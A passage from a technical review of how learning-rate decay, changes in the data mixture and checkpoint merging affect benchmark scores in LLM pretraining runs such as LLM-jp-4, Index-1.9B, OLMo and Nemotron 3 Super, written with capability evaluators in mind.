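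The branches are more informative than a single decay at the end of a run, because one late jump could just coincide with the model gaining some ability at that point in its training. Here, scores rose at three widely separated points in Phase 1, each time just after the learning rate began to fall, while the main run continued to improve steadily. Hu and colleagues had made the same argument about the loss of a model with 36 million weights.

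The first two branches also provide matched pairs, because the main run went on to reach the same token counts at the full learning rate. If $S(T)$ is a score after $T$ tokens, the effect of the decay is

$$S_{\text{branch}}(T) - S_{\text{main}}(T)$$

and not the difference between the end of the branch and the raw checkpoint it started from. That second difference includes whatever the model would have gained anyway from 0.21 trillion more tokens. The correction matters most for the first branch, which added 11% to the training so far, and less for the third, which added 3.5%.

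Earlier theories differ on how much each of the four decays should lower the loss. In the formula of Tissue and colleagues, the reduction from a long decay depends almost entirely on the peak learning rate, so it should be nearly the same each time. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the reduction grows with training length, which would make it larger for the third branch than for the first. On the river-valley account, the larger batches of Phase 2 should reduce the bouncing and leave less for the decay to recover. These predictions could be tested with loss values from all four decays but not with benchmark scores, because equal falls in loss can change a score by very different amounts.

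The timing matters to evaluators even without exact scores. An evaluator who tested the raw checkpoint at 10 trillion tokens, when pretraining was about 96% complete, would still have missed the sharp rise. A decay branch from the same checkpoint would have shown it after another 0.42 trillion tokens of training.

### The same data on both sides of the decay

Many developers introduce better data when they start lowering the learning rate. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the decay coincides with a switch to higher-quality data. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil and English model whose learning rate, data mixture and training passage length all changed at once, and warns that the loss curve cannot show how much each change contributed.

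LLM-jp-4 is a cleaner case because the documented change in its data mixture comes between the two phases, well before the final decay. Liu and colleagues list a sampling weight, or how often training draws on a source, for every data source in each phase. Only three weights differ, because the team replaced one collection of code with a larger one and added a collection of mathematical web pages. By these weights, code rose from about 8% of the tokens to 15%, and sources labelled as mathematics rose from 1.3% to 3.4%. The report describes no further change at the start of any decay, and the batch size and the passage length of 4,096 tokens also stayed fixed within each phase.

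The data mixture includes GSM8K itself in both phases, at the highest sampling weight. The model would have gone through that source about 2.3 times in Phase 1 and 1.4 times in Phase 2, but only about 0.14 times during the final decay, so extra training on those problems is unlikely to have caused the late rise. However, the model had trained on this kind of problem throughout pretraining, and decay might have a different effect on an ability that appears rarely in the training text.

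Comparisons across the phase boundary are harder to interpret because the team changed the data, quadrupled the 8B model's batch size and started a new warmup at that point. Some of the improvement in Phase 2 could therefore come from the larger batch size instead of the new code and mathematics data.

### Why written reasoning may gain most

GSM8K and BBH may have stood out because small improvements multiply over a long written answer, as in the earlier 20-token example. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

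Scores on these benchmarks are also very sensitive to data. Mid-training began with a new data mixture, half of it examples of instructions and responses, and the learning rate rose from zero over 2,000 steps. GSM8K and BBH scores jumped again during those steps, even though the learning rate was rising instead of falling. The GSM8K score later declined, then recovered in post-training. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model had temporarily specialised in the mid-training data.

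An earlier experiment by the project shows how large such swings can be. Eguchi, Hosokara and Nakayama (2025) trained a 7.7-billion-parameter model on a mid-training mixture from OLMo 2, another open model, and either held the learning rate at its final pretraining value or lowered it to zero. The model scored 14.86% on GSM8K at the start.

| Tokens of new data (approximate) | GSM8K, fixed learning rate | GSM8K, decay to zero |
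|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 51.25% | 46.85% |
| 300 billion | 17.74% | 34.04% |

New data raised the score by 36 points without any decay, but the run with six times as much of that data lacked most of the gain. The fixed rate did better on the short run and worse on the long one. A jump in the GSM8K score is therefore weak evidence of an annealing effect unless the data mixture stays the same, as it did in Phase 2 of LLM-jp-4.

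Both benchmark collections test ordinary knowledge, language and reasoning, and the team used them during pretraining only to track progress. The report includes no tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems. The team also ran a safety benchmark, AnswerCarefully, but it measures how cautiously the finished assistant responds in Japanese, not how much it could help someone with harmful aims. The models are mid-sized, so the results do not show how much decay would raise a dangerous ability in a much larger model.

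### Other open runs

Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs in detail, trained a model of similar size and decayed its learning rate many times without changing the data. *Marin 8B Retrospective* describes a first phase of 2.7 trillion tokens, 93% of them from one collection of web text. The team at first lowered the learning rate for 1,000 steps (about 4 billion tokens) in every 10,000, then switched to 2,000 steps in every 20,000 after step 200,000.

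The longer decays clearly lowered the loss on text that resembled the training data, but raised it on several other collections, including posts from Reddit and Twitter. The team traced the higher loss to formatting. Some test passages ended with a space, which the training text did not, and after a longer decay the model gave that space a lower probability. Similarly, a score on a benchmark that requires an unusual format could fall even when the underlying ability has improved.

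In the next phase, Marin replaced these short decays with a running average of the weights. On one collection of web text, the averaged model's loss was consistently about 0.015 bits per byte lower than the raw model's, or roughly 0.05 nats per token if a token is about four and a half bytes. The gap showed no trend while the learning rate and data stayed the same. This looks like the level bias described earlier, at least for the part of the late gain that averaging recovers.

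A decay can also go wrong, as it did when the Marin team lowered an already decayed model's learning rate by another factor of ten and the training loss slowly rose. The output layer's weights were growing out of control, and a penalty on the size of the layer's outputs solved the problem. An evaluator who relied on such a faulty branch could underestimate the finished model. The project's main decays don't isolate the effect of the learning rate on benchmark scores either, because the team changed the data at the same time. The first ended with 65.3% on MMLU and 50.9% on GSM8K.

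The largest set of open runs with unchanged data comes from Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They trained models with 0.13 to 1.7 billion weights, each on one of nine main datasets, for up to a trillion tokens. Every run used WSD with a decay over the last 20% of training. They tested every intermediate checkpoint on 11 benchmarks and released the checkpoints, so other researchers can measure the late gain on their own tests.

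Nezhurina and colleagues, who were comparing datasets rather than measuring decay, found that the ranking of conventional web datasets by average score stayed broadly the same throughout training. Raw checkpoints therefore seem good enough for choosing between such datasets, as long as the runs share a schedule and a model size. They are less useful for measuring harder abilities. Even after the decay, the 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, scored 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

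## Index-1.9B, Llama 3 and OLMo: separating better data from a lower learning rate

LLM-jp-4's scores rose as the learning rate fell, even though its training data stayed the same. Most developers save their best text for a late stage called mid-training, which favours mathematics, code, textbooks and examples of good answers, and they lower the learning rate during the same stage. If scores then jump, a single run can't show which change was responsible.

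Four branches from one raw checkpoint can. One continues as before, one switches to the new data, one lowers the learning rate, and one does both. If $S$ is the score at the end of a branch, the total gain splits into

$$S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{neither}} = (S_{\text{data}}-S_{\text{neither}}) + (S_{\text{rate}}-S_{\text{neither}}) + I$$

where $I$ is the interaction, meaning whatever the two changes add or take away when they happen together. Few projects have trained all four branches.

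### Llama 3, OLMo 2 and their successors

The best-known early case is in Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Annealing on mathematics and code raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on GSM8K and MATH, but barely improved those of the 405-billion-parameter model. The larger model may already have learned what the extra examples taught the smaller one. The difference between the models fits better data as an explanation more than a lower learning rate, because Tissue and colleagues and Ajroldi and colleagues both found that larger models gain more from learning-rate decay. The larger model's scores probably also had less room to rise.

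The Allen Institute for AI made the combination of new data and a falling learning rate a standard part of training its open OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes building a data mixture for chosen subjects, then restarting training on it while lowering the learning rate linearly to zero. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), mathematics made up about a fifth of the 50-billion-token version of that mixture. OLMo-2-1B made its large gain on addition problems during this stage, so the gain can't be attributed to the data or the learning rate alone. For the larger OLMo 2 models, the team also repeated the stage with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting weights, which adds a third possible cause of any gains in those models.

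The OLMo 2 team ran one test of the learning rate, using four runs with different peak rates. They took a checkpoint from each run at 300 billion tokens and trained it for another 50 billion while decaying the learning rate to zero. They then repeated the test with two of the peaks after 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The final benchmark scores were within 0.1 points of each other. Doubling the peak therefore made almost no difference after decay, but the test does not show how much the decay itself raised the scores.

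The next version, *Olmo 3* (2025), used a new 100-billion-token mixture that included worked reasoning and 5% instruction examples, with text that overlapped its evaluation benchmarks removed. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model trained on that mixture with a linear learning-rate decay. Its developers trained three versions on slightly different data and averaged them, and the average beat each version. Data, learning rate and averaging again all changed in the same stage.

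### Index-1.9B: schedules and data compared

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of better data from those of a lower learning rate. It describes Index-1.9B, a model with 1.9 billion weights, trained at the Chinese video company Bilibili on 2.8 trillion tokens of mainly Chinese and English text.

The Index-1.9B report first compares learning-rate schedules alone, using models with 100 million parameters trained on a trillion tokens each. Models trained with cosine, linear and WSD schedules reached essentially the same validation loss and similar benchmark scores.

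The Index-1.9B team then trained four more models, using cosine or WSD, with or without extra curated text in the last 10% of training (such as books, encyclopedias and academic papers). WSD with the extra curated text had the best average score, 38.10. With cosine, the same text slightly lowered the score.

Li and colleagues suspect that a model needs time to adapt to new data and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this. The arithmetic makes that plausible. If both schedules start from the same peak and end at 10% of it, as in the earlier comparison, and the WSD decay is linear, the learning rate over the last tenth of training averages 55% of the peak under WSD and 11% under cosine. The curated text would therefore have about five times as much influence on the weights under WSD.

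This comparison includes all four combinations, and it shows that new data helps more when it arrives before most of the decay. Because both schedules lower the learning rate, it doesn't show how much the decay adds. Li and colleagues report no repeat runs, so small differences between the four scores could be noise.

The released Index-1.9B model was trained with both better data and a lower learning rate at the end. Over the last 400 billion tokens, or 14% of training, the learning rate fell from 0.0005 to 1% of that value while the share of curated text rose substantially. Benchmark scores kept improving throughout this period.

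### Seven per cent instruction data

Li and colleagues' cleanest experiment tested the effect of data that resembles the benchmarks. They trained two decay branches from the same raw checkpoint, each for 50,000 steps, or about 200 billion tokens at the main run's batch size. Both branches had the lower learning rate and the extra curated text. They differed only in that 7% of the second branch's data was instruction examples.

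| Benchmark | Without instruction data | With 7% instruction data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 | +7.46 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 42.35 | 49.79 | +7.44 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 43.61 | 52.41 | +8.80 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 42.75 | 59.57 | +16.82 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 61.61 | 78.86 | +17.25 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 | 57.80 | −5.41 |
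| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 | +16.08 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.20 | 18.29 | +6.09 |

Both branches used the same learning rate, so it cannot explain these differences. Adding a small share of instruction data more than doubled the GSM8K score. Anyone who compared only the raw checkpoint with the second branch could easily have credited that gain to annealing.

The released models show a similar pattern. Index-1.9B, which was trained on instruction data during its decay, averages 64.92 on the first six benchmarks in the table, and a version trained without such data averages 50.61. But HellaSwag, which fell by 5 points in the short experiment, is 18 points higher with instruction data in the released models (80.69, compared with 62.63 without it). Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The higher score also exceeds the 76.22 they measured for Llama 2 13B, a much larger model,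 so it may partly reflect training on this kind of question.

Scores rose sharply in both branches when the learning rate began to decay. But even the branch without instruction data had more curated text than before, so its rise can't be attributed to the lower learning rate alone. Li and colleagues released a checkpoint from before the decay, which other researchers could use to train the missing branch, where the learning rate falls and the data stays the same.

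Benchmark scores in the same run also jumped at a point where neither better data nor a lower learning rate can explain it. Between 1 trillion and 1.2 trillion tokens, with a constant learning rate and an unchanged mixture, MMLU rose from about 26 to 33 and C-Eval from about 27 to 36. If the decay had started at that point, researchers would probably have attributed these gains to it.

### Crediting the data alone

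Developers who change the data and the learning rate together sometimes name only one as the cause of the gain. In *MiniLingua*, Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) describe a one-billion-parameter model for 13 European languages. They lowered its learning rate to zero over the last 10% of training and raised the share of high-quality text to 30%. They attribute the sharp late fall in loss entirely to the better text, which is easier to predict.

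Aksenova and colleagues have some evidence for this. In trial decays, the test loss ended at 2.30 nats with 10% high-quality text and at 2.16 with 30%. The data mixture therefore accounts for a difference of 0.14 nats, but we can't tell what share of the whole fall that is without a trial on unchanged data at a constant rate. They had also cut the learning rate earlier, from 0.0025 to 0.0005. On the river-valley account, that cut should already have removed about four fifths of the loss caused by bouncing. The data could therefore have caused an unusually large share of the final fall, though probably not all of it.

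In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe Soofi S, a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion weights. After 20 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, they switched to a higher-quality data mixture and lowered the rate to 1% of its peak over 5 trillion tokens. They similarly attribute the sharp fall in loss to the new dataset, while noting that the fall tracked the learning rate.

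Later in the same run, they trained for another 1.58 trillion tokens at the low rate and then tried decaying it to zero. Benchmark scores did not clearly improve, and they discarded the resulting checkpoints. This is weak evidence about the effect of the main decay, because if the loss from bouncing is proportional to the learning rate, the main decay had already removed about 99% of it.

Switching data also makes training loss harder to interpret. Training loss is measured on the current training text, so a switch to more predictable text lowers it immediately, before the model has learned anything from that text. Only loss on a fixed set of held-out text can show whether the model has improved.

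### From 35.3 to 83.3 on GSM8K

Benchmark scores have an equivalent problem when the prompt changes. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, October 2026) reported a large gain for a looped language model with 1.4 billion weights, which passes each token through the same layers several times. The model scored 35.3% on GSM8K after 210 billion tokens of pretraining and 83.3% after another 100 billion tokens of mid-training.

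The first test's prompt was plain text with five solved examples, while the second's had no examples and used the chat format of the mid-training data. A model may fail problems it can solve when they are in an unfamiliar format, such as plain text for a model trained on chat data, or chat for a base model. Five-shot MMLU rose by only about nine points over the same stage, but it tests knowledge more than calculation, so it can't be used to work out how much of the 48-point rise on GSM8K came from the format.

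The learning rate probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Pretraining had already lowered it to 10% of its peak, and mid-training raised it to a third of that peak before lowering it again. The new data were instructions and responses that emphasized mathematics and reasoning, and Marchenko and colleagues calculated the training loss only on the responses. Data, training objective, learning rate and prompt all differ between the two scores.

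### Good data that arrives too late

Better data and a lower learning rate are hard to separate as causes, partly because each changes the other's effect. Training on a passage at a tenth of the peak learning rate moves the weights roughly a tenth as far, so a late decay also reduces how much the model learns from the final data.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, measured how large this effect can be when useful data is scarce. They trained models with 150 million weights on about 4 billion tokens, mostly web text. At the end of training, they made 32 passes over the target data, which was only 4 million tokens from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Decaying the learning rate over the whole run would have required 28.47 times as much target data to reach the same loss on mathematics as decaying it over the last 10%.

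The repeated target data filled about the last 3% of training. Over that stretch, the learning rate averages about 1.6% of its peak if it decays linearly across the whole run, and about 16% if it decays over the last tenth. The multiple of 28.47 is less certain. Kotha and Liang derived it from a curve fitted to runs with 4 to 64 million target tokens, a 16-fold range, so a 28-fold ratio must extend past the data on at least one side. They also had to measure loss because their small models scored no better than chance on benchmarks.

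Luo, Sun and colleagues had made the general argument in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025). They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, with web pages either in random order or sorted from lowest to highest estimated quality. At a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower validation loss. The advantage shrank as the decay became longer or ended at a lower rate. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks. The constant-rate runs use an average of their last six checkpoints.

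| Schedule | Random order | Lowest to highest quality |
|---|---|---|
| WSD, decay to near zero | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant rate, averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Sorting adds about a point in one row and subtracts 0.2 in the other. These differences are small, but the validation losses support the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues also found that the best final learning rate was about a third of the peak with sorted data and close to zero with randomly ordered data.

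### When to bring in the new data

The most thorough test of the interaction is *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, published in October 2026 and based on more than 250 runs. The main model had 630 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed number of FineMath tokens. The runs differed in where the FineMath tokens appeared within those 21 billion and in how the learning rate changed.

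Changing only the learning rate could change which data plan gave the lower loss on mathematics. The loss was lowest with all the FineMath at the end when the rate was constant, but if the rate fell throughout the continuation, mixing FineMath with web text earlier gave a lower loss than saving it for the end.

Part of the explanation is a quantity in the paper's mathematical model, the total learning rate that the new data receives:

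$$R = \int_0^T \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt$$

$\eta(t)$ is the learning rate, $\gamma(t)$ is the share of new data in the batch, and $T$ is the length of the continuation. The table gives $R$ when a tenth of the tokens are FineMath and the learning rate falls linearly to 2% of its peak, as in the experiments.

| Learning rate | Position of FineMath | $R$, compared with a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Anywhere | 100% |
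| Falls over the whole continuation | Spread evenly | 51% |
| Falls over the whole continuation | Last tenth | 7% |
| Falls from the point where FineMath enters | Last tenth | 51% |
| Falls over the last 40% of the FineMath stage | Last tenth | 80% |

A high $R$ helps the model learn the new material, but a constant rate removes none of the noise, so the best schedules kept the rate high when the new data entered and lowered it later. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the length of the decay, the best decay took up 10% to 40% of the time after the new data entered.

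Many developers instead start decaying the learning rate when they introduce the new data. In the 630-million-parameter model, this gave a lower loss on mathematics than a constant rate did. In a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, it gave a higher loss than a constant rate in all three main settings. A late decay did better than both options in each model.

Bergsma and colleagues also suggest that saving the best data for last, as in Llama 3, may be a mistake. They tested finished models on the models' own training batches and found that, when the learning rate decayed linearly to zero, the loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the final phase. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) predicts where this loss will be lowest and places the best data there. With schedules that lower the learning rate in steps, that point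 can come well before the end of training.

### Designs that separate the causes

The simplest useful design changes one thing between two branches. The Index instruction experiment kept the decay the same and varied the data, which measures the data's effect under that schedule. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to compare many sources this way. Each small trial run takes half its tokens from the earlier mixture and half from one new source.

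Training models on the same data with different learning-rate schedules measures the effect of decay for that data. Eguchi and colleagues did this with the OLMo 2 mixture and found that the better schedule depended on the length of the run. The best schedule for mid-training also depends on the schedule used before it. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a model that had trained at a constant rate got its best mid-training scores when the rate then decayed to zero, while a model whose rate had already fallen to 10% of its peak did better when the rate then stayed constant.

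Measuring the interaction between data and learning rate takes all four branches, because neither kind of pair reveals it. The branches must start from the same raw checkpoint and train on the same number of tokens, and developers should test them with the same prompts and held-out text. Repeating each branch with the data in a different order would show how much of any difference between branches is noise.

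Training four branches of a large model takes a lot of compute. Developers can use less by switching the data first, keeping the learning rate high for a while and starting the decay later, which at least separates the two changes in time. LLM-jp-4's developers did this in Phase 2. The October 2026 experiments suggest that this order can also produce a better model.

An evaluator who only wants to forecast the finished model's capabilities can run one branch with the planned data and learning-rate decay, without separating their effects. Separating them matters if those plans may change, or if the evaluator wants to know what someone with a raw checkpoint could achieve without the developer's data.

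## Nemotron 3 Super: averaging checkpoints instead of decaying them

Because decay branches take a lot of extra training, NVIDIA tracked the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion weights, by merging checkpoints. Each time the developers saved a checkpoint, they averaged its weights with those of other recent checkpoints and tested the result.

### From checkpoints to a merged model

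To merge checkpoints, developers choose a window, such as the last 100 billion tokens of the stable phase, and give each checkpoint in it a share $c_j$, with the shares adding up to one. For every weight in the network, they multiply its value in each checkpoint by that checkpoint's share and add the results:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_{j=0}^{k} c_j\,\theta_j$$

The merged model has the same size and structure as the original checkpoints. It usually scores higher than the latest checkpoint because averaging cancels much of the weights' bouncing between the sides of the loss valley.

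In *WSM*, a team at the Chinese company Ant Group worked out which shares imitate which decay. Let $u_i$ be the total change in the weights between checkpoint $i-1$ and checkpoint $i$. Each checkpoint is the oldest one plus all the changes since, so the merged model is

$$\hat\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,u_i, \qquad w_i = c_i + c_{i+1} + \dots + c_k$$

An early change is present in nearly every checkpoint in the window, so the merged model keeps most of it. A late change is present in only a few. The fractions $w_i$ therefore fall across the window, much as the learning rate falls during a decay phase. The calculation also runs backwards. A developer can pick any curve that starts at or below one and never rises, and get the shares from

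$$c_k = w_k, \qquad c_j = w_j - w_{j+1}, \qquad c_0 = 1 - w_1$$

Suppose a single weight has the values 0.40, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.56 in four successive checkpoints. The changes are +0.12, −0.08 and +0.12. With equal shares, the merged value is 0.48, which is also 0.40 plus 75% of the first change, 50% of the second and 25% of the third. Other shares give other curves:

| Decay imitated | Shares, oldest to newest | Fraction kept of each change | Merged value |
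|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.480 |
| One minus square root | 0.50, 0.21, 0.16, 0.13 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.13 | 0.453 |
| High for longer, then a late drop | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.500 |

The square-root shape gives the oldest checkpoint half of the total weight, because a learning rate that drops steeply at the start shrinks nearly all later updates.

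Merging checkpoints only approximates real decay. When the learning rate falls, the model takes smaller steps, so it reaches different weights and computes different gradients there. Merging can only rescale the updates made during the full-rate run.

### How many checkpoints to merge

In the simple two-direction valley, averaging $n$ checkpoints equally leaves $1/n$ of the excess loss from bouncing, provided they are far enough apart for their bounces to be unrelated. Ant Group's team ran a test that allows a rough check of this, varying the number of checkpoints taken from a fixed window of 80 billion tokens. The scores below are averages over 35 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, calculated from the category scores in *WSM*. They leave out the language tasks because the single checkpoint's figure for those appears to cover a different set of benchmarks.

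| Checkpoints merged | Average score | Excess left in the simple valley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 60.8 | 50% |
| 4 | 61.5 | 25% |
| 8 | 61.9 | 13% |
| 16 | 61.8 | 6% |

Each doubling adds about half as much as the one before, until the last adds nothing. Four checkpoints already bring most of the benefit.

The best spacing depends on the model. ByteDance's Seed team tested merging on models with up to 200 billion weights in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025). They recommend intervals of about 4 billion tokens for a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights and about 80 billion tokens for one with 100 billion. Early in a run, at 204 billion tokens, merges of widely spaced checkpoints scored below the unmerged model, probably because they included checkpoints from when the weights were still changing quickly.

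### Merged and decayed models compared

The Seed team trained a model with 13 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, then split the run into two branches and trained each on another 250 billion, one at a constant learning rate and one with decay. Merged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch performed much better than the decayed branch at first and about as well later. The later tie is the more useful result for an evaluator, since the early lead was to be expected when the other branch had barely begun its decay.

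Ant Group's team made the comparison at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens in a longer run. At each point, they started a decay of 100 billion tokens and merged four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion. The merged models' scores closely followed those of the decayed ones.

In their main experiment, merging checkpoints worked better than decaying the learning rate. They trained a model with 16.3 billion weights on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant rate, then switched to better data for another 400 billion. On one branch they lowered the rate along the square-root curve, and on the other they kept it constant and merged the checkpoints. Over 41 benchmarks, the decayed model averaged 62.67. Merging scored 63.95 with equal shares and 64.06 with shares that imitate the square-root curve. A moving average that gives the latest checkpoints larger shares scored 63.01.

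That lead of 1.3 or 1.4 points may overstate the benefit of merging. The team reported the best-scoring checkpoint for each method, and merging had more candidates because they tried several windows. The biggest difference with equal shares was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, where the decayed model scored 24.8%, no better than guessing.

The two branches also learned different amounts from the better data. The square-root decay cuts the average learning rate over the 400 billion tokens to a third of its peak. An equal-weight merge of the last 12 checkpoints keeps the changes from the first 125 billion tokens at full strength and the later changes at half strength on average, or about 66% overall. Merging may therefore have done better partly because it acted like a shorter, later decay, which also did better in the experiments on data timing. The team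 noticed that merging's advantage over decay was smaller when the data did not change.

In the same project, the merged model had a higher loss than the decayed model (0.697 versus 0.675), even though it scored higher on benchmarks. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) also found that averaging gave a higher loss than decay, across models with 33 million to 360 million weights. The best averaging windows in those experiments were short, at most 2,500 steps or 256 million tokens.

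Those experiments also included averages of checkpoints from the middle of a cosine run. The averaged models came close to the losses of shorter cosine runs that finished at the same points, so averaging could have removed much of the mid-run error that Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out.

### The readings from Nemotron 3 Super

Nemotron 3 Super is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 12 billion of its weights for each token. Its learning rate rose to a peak of 0.00045 over the first 200 billion tokens and stayed there until 20 trillion tokens. Over the last 5 trillion, it fell along the square-root curve to 1% of the peak.

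The developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens. At each one, they made three merged models by averaging the checkpoints from windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens, weighting the checkpoints to imitate the square-root decay. They tested all three and kept the best. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that during the stable phase, the best merge scored 2 to 4 points above the corresponding raw checkpoint on the average of 12 benchmarks.

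Picking the best of three scores slightly favours merging, since random error will sometimes raise one of them. If the three errors were independent, the best score would be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, but the bias is smaller here because the windows share checkpoints. The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. Four of the 12 are short Python programming tests, and the Seed team saw especially large gains on one of these, HumanEval, where merging raised their 13-billion-weight model's score from 31.1 to 36.6 and a 100-billion-weight model's from 54.3 to 61.6. The larger models gained less on BBH, the set of hard reasoning tasks.

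The gap between merged and unmerged checkpoints narrowed once the learning rate began to fall and had nearly closed by 25 trillion tokens, as the valley account predicts.

NVIDIA estimates that merging could save about 4 trillion tokens of training on a schedule like this one. It assumes that a developer would otherwise run about two decay branches of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion, which together equal 16% of the 25 trillion tokens in the main run. That set of branches is plausible, but the actual saving depends on the number and length of the branches a developer would have run. Four branches as short as those of LLM-jp-4, at 0.21 trillion tokens each, would add only about 3% to the main run.

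Merging instead requires storing multiple checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a 120-billion-weight model takes up about 240 gigabytes, and the 20 checkpoints of a 500-billion-token window take up nearly 5 terabytes. Storing them costs little compared with training on trillions of extra tokens.

### Where merging stops keeping up

NVIDIA's developers also used a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, to test Ant Group's claim that merging checkpoints works better than decaying the learning rate. Merging did work better when it imitated a short decay of about 500 billion tokens. With windows of 1 trillion and 1.5 trillion tokens, merged models were no better than models trained with a real decay.

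The two teams therefore agree where their tests overlap, since Ant Group's decay lasted 400 billion tokens. They differ on whether the result extends to long decays, which only NVIDIA tested. NVIDIA concludes that merging works best as a substitute for short decays. It cautions that it tried only one way of weighting the checkpoints and one spacing between them, so other choices might work better.

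They offer no mechanism, but the valley account suggests one. With square-root shares and checkpoints 25 billion tokens apart, a 500-billion-token window already removes about 91% of the excess from bouncing. Tripling the window raises that to about 97%, which is only a small gain. A real decay over a trillion tokens, however, trains the model for a long time with small steps, and Belloni and colleagues suggest that small steps let it follow directions it could not follow with large ones.

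Merging checkpoints after a decay has produced only small changes. Droste and colleagues tested 22 merges of checkpoints from the German-English model Soofi S, all taken during or after its main decay. No merge beat their selected checkpoint on every measure. The best-ranked one raised average accuracy on German tasks from 80.10% to 80.34% and lowered it on English tasks from 77.39% to 77.28%. By the time of the selected checkpoint, the learning rate had long been at 1% of its peak, so there was little fluctuation in the weights to average out. The team merged no checkpoints from the stable phase, so the test doesn't show how well merging would have worked there. Ant Group's team also gained nothing by merging checkpoints from within a decay, or by decaying a model they had already merged.

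NVIDIA nevertheless used a merge with a 500-billion-token window as Nemotron 3 Super's final base model. It also used a merge for the model's successor, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The successor has 550 billion weights and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, with the learning rate decaying over the last 5 trillion. The developers tracked that run throughout using 500-billion-token merges. At the end, they made many merges with windows from 125 billion to 1 trillion tokens and chose one that balanced knowledge, mathematics and code. Even if averaging adds little after a decay, it gives developers many slightly different models to choose from.

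### What a merged reading leaves out

A merged model reflects only the data its checkpoints were trained on. Both Nemotron runs switched to a higher-quality data mixture as the decay began, at 20 trillion tokens for Super and 15 trillion for Ultra. A merge made just before the switch therefore reflects none of the final 5 trillion tokens.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes trials in which NVIDIA tested new data by training late checkpoints of related models on another 100 billion tokens, with and without particular datasets. A collection of legal texts and questions raised the average on LegalBench, a large set of legal tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. Synthetic questions modelled on the training sets of public benchmarks raised GPQA from 30.8 to 41.9, although average mathematics scores barely changed. Some of the GPQA gain may come from practice with the question format. But both gains are several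 times the 2 to 4 points that merging recovered on NVIDIA's general average, and a merge of earlier checkpoints would not have produced them.

This is a particular problem for capability evaluations, which often concern one specialised field. If a developer plans to add much more biology or computer-security text during the decay phase, a merged model from before that phase could perform much worse in that field than the finished model. The evaluator could instead train a branch on the planned data at a constant learning rate and merge its checkpoints, as Ant Group's team did, but this would take about as much training as an ordinary decay branch of the same length.

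A merged checkpoint's score also leaves out whatever a long decay teaches the model beyond removing the bouncing. NVIDIA's tests at 1 trillion and 1.5 trillion tokens don't show how large that gain is, and nobody has published a similar test for a decay of 5 trillion tokens. For a short decay on unchanged data, the merged score is a good estimate of the decayed score, usually within a point or two on broad averages. Before a long decay on new data, it is still a better estimate than the raw score, but the finished model will probably score higher.

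## Models trained without decay: which checkpoint is stronger after fine-tuning

Merging estimates how a base model would score after decay, but the models the public uses have also been post-trained, and the better base model does not always remain better after that step. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (ICLR 2026), a team from Tohoku University and SB Intuitions trained models with and without decay, then fine-tuned them all. The models trained without decay had a higher loss before fine-tuning but better average scores after it.

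### Seven schedules, one fine-tuning recipe

The team trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on FineWeb-Edu, using about 350 billion tokens for the smaller size and 500 billion for the larger. (The larger model's listed step count and batch size multiply to about a trillion tokens, so one of the figures must be wrong.) At each size, one model kept its peak learning rate of 0.0003 to the end. The other six lowered the rate to either 10% of the peak or zero, using WSD with a decay over the last quarter, a cosine schedule, or a linear decay over the whole run.

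In a second set of runs, the team added mid-training on the OLMo 2 mixture, with the learning rate either constant or falling to zero. In a third set, they trained the smaller model on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for its size, with and without another 500 billion tokens of mid-training.

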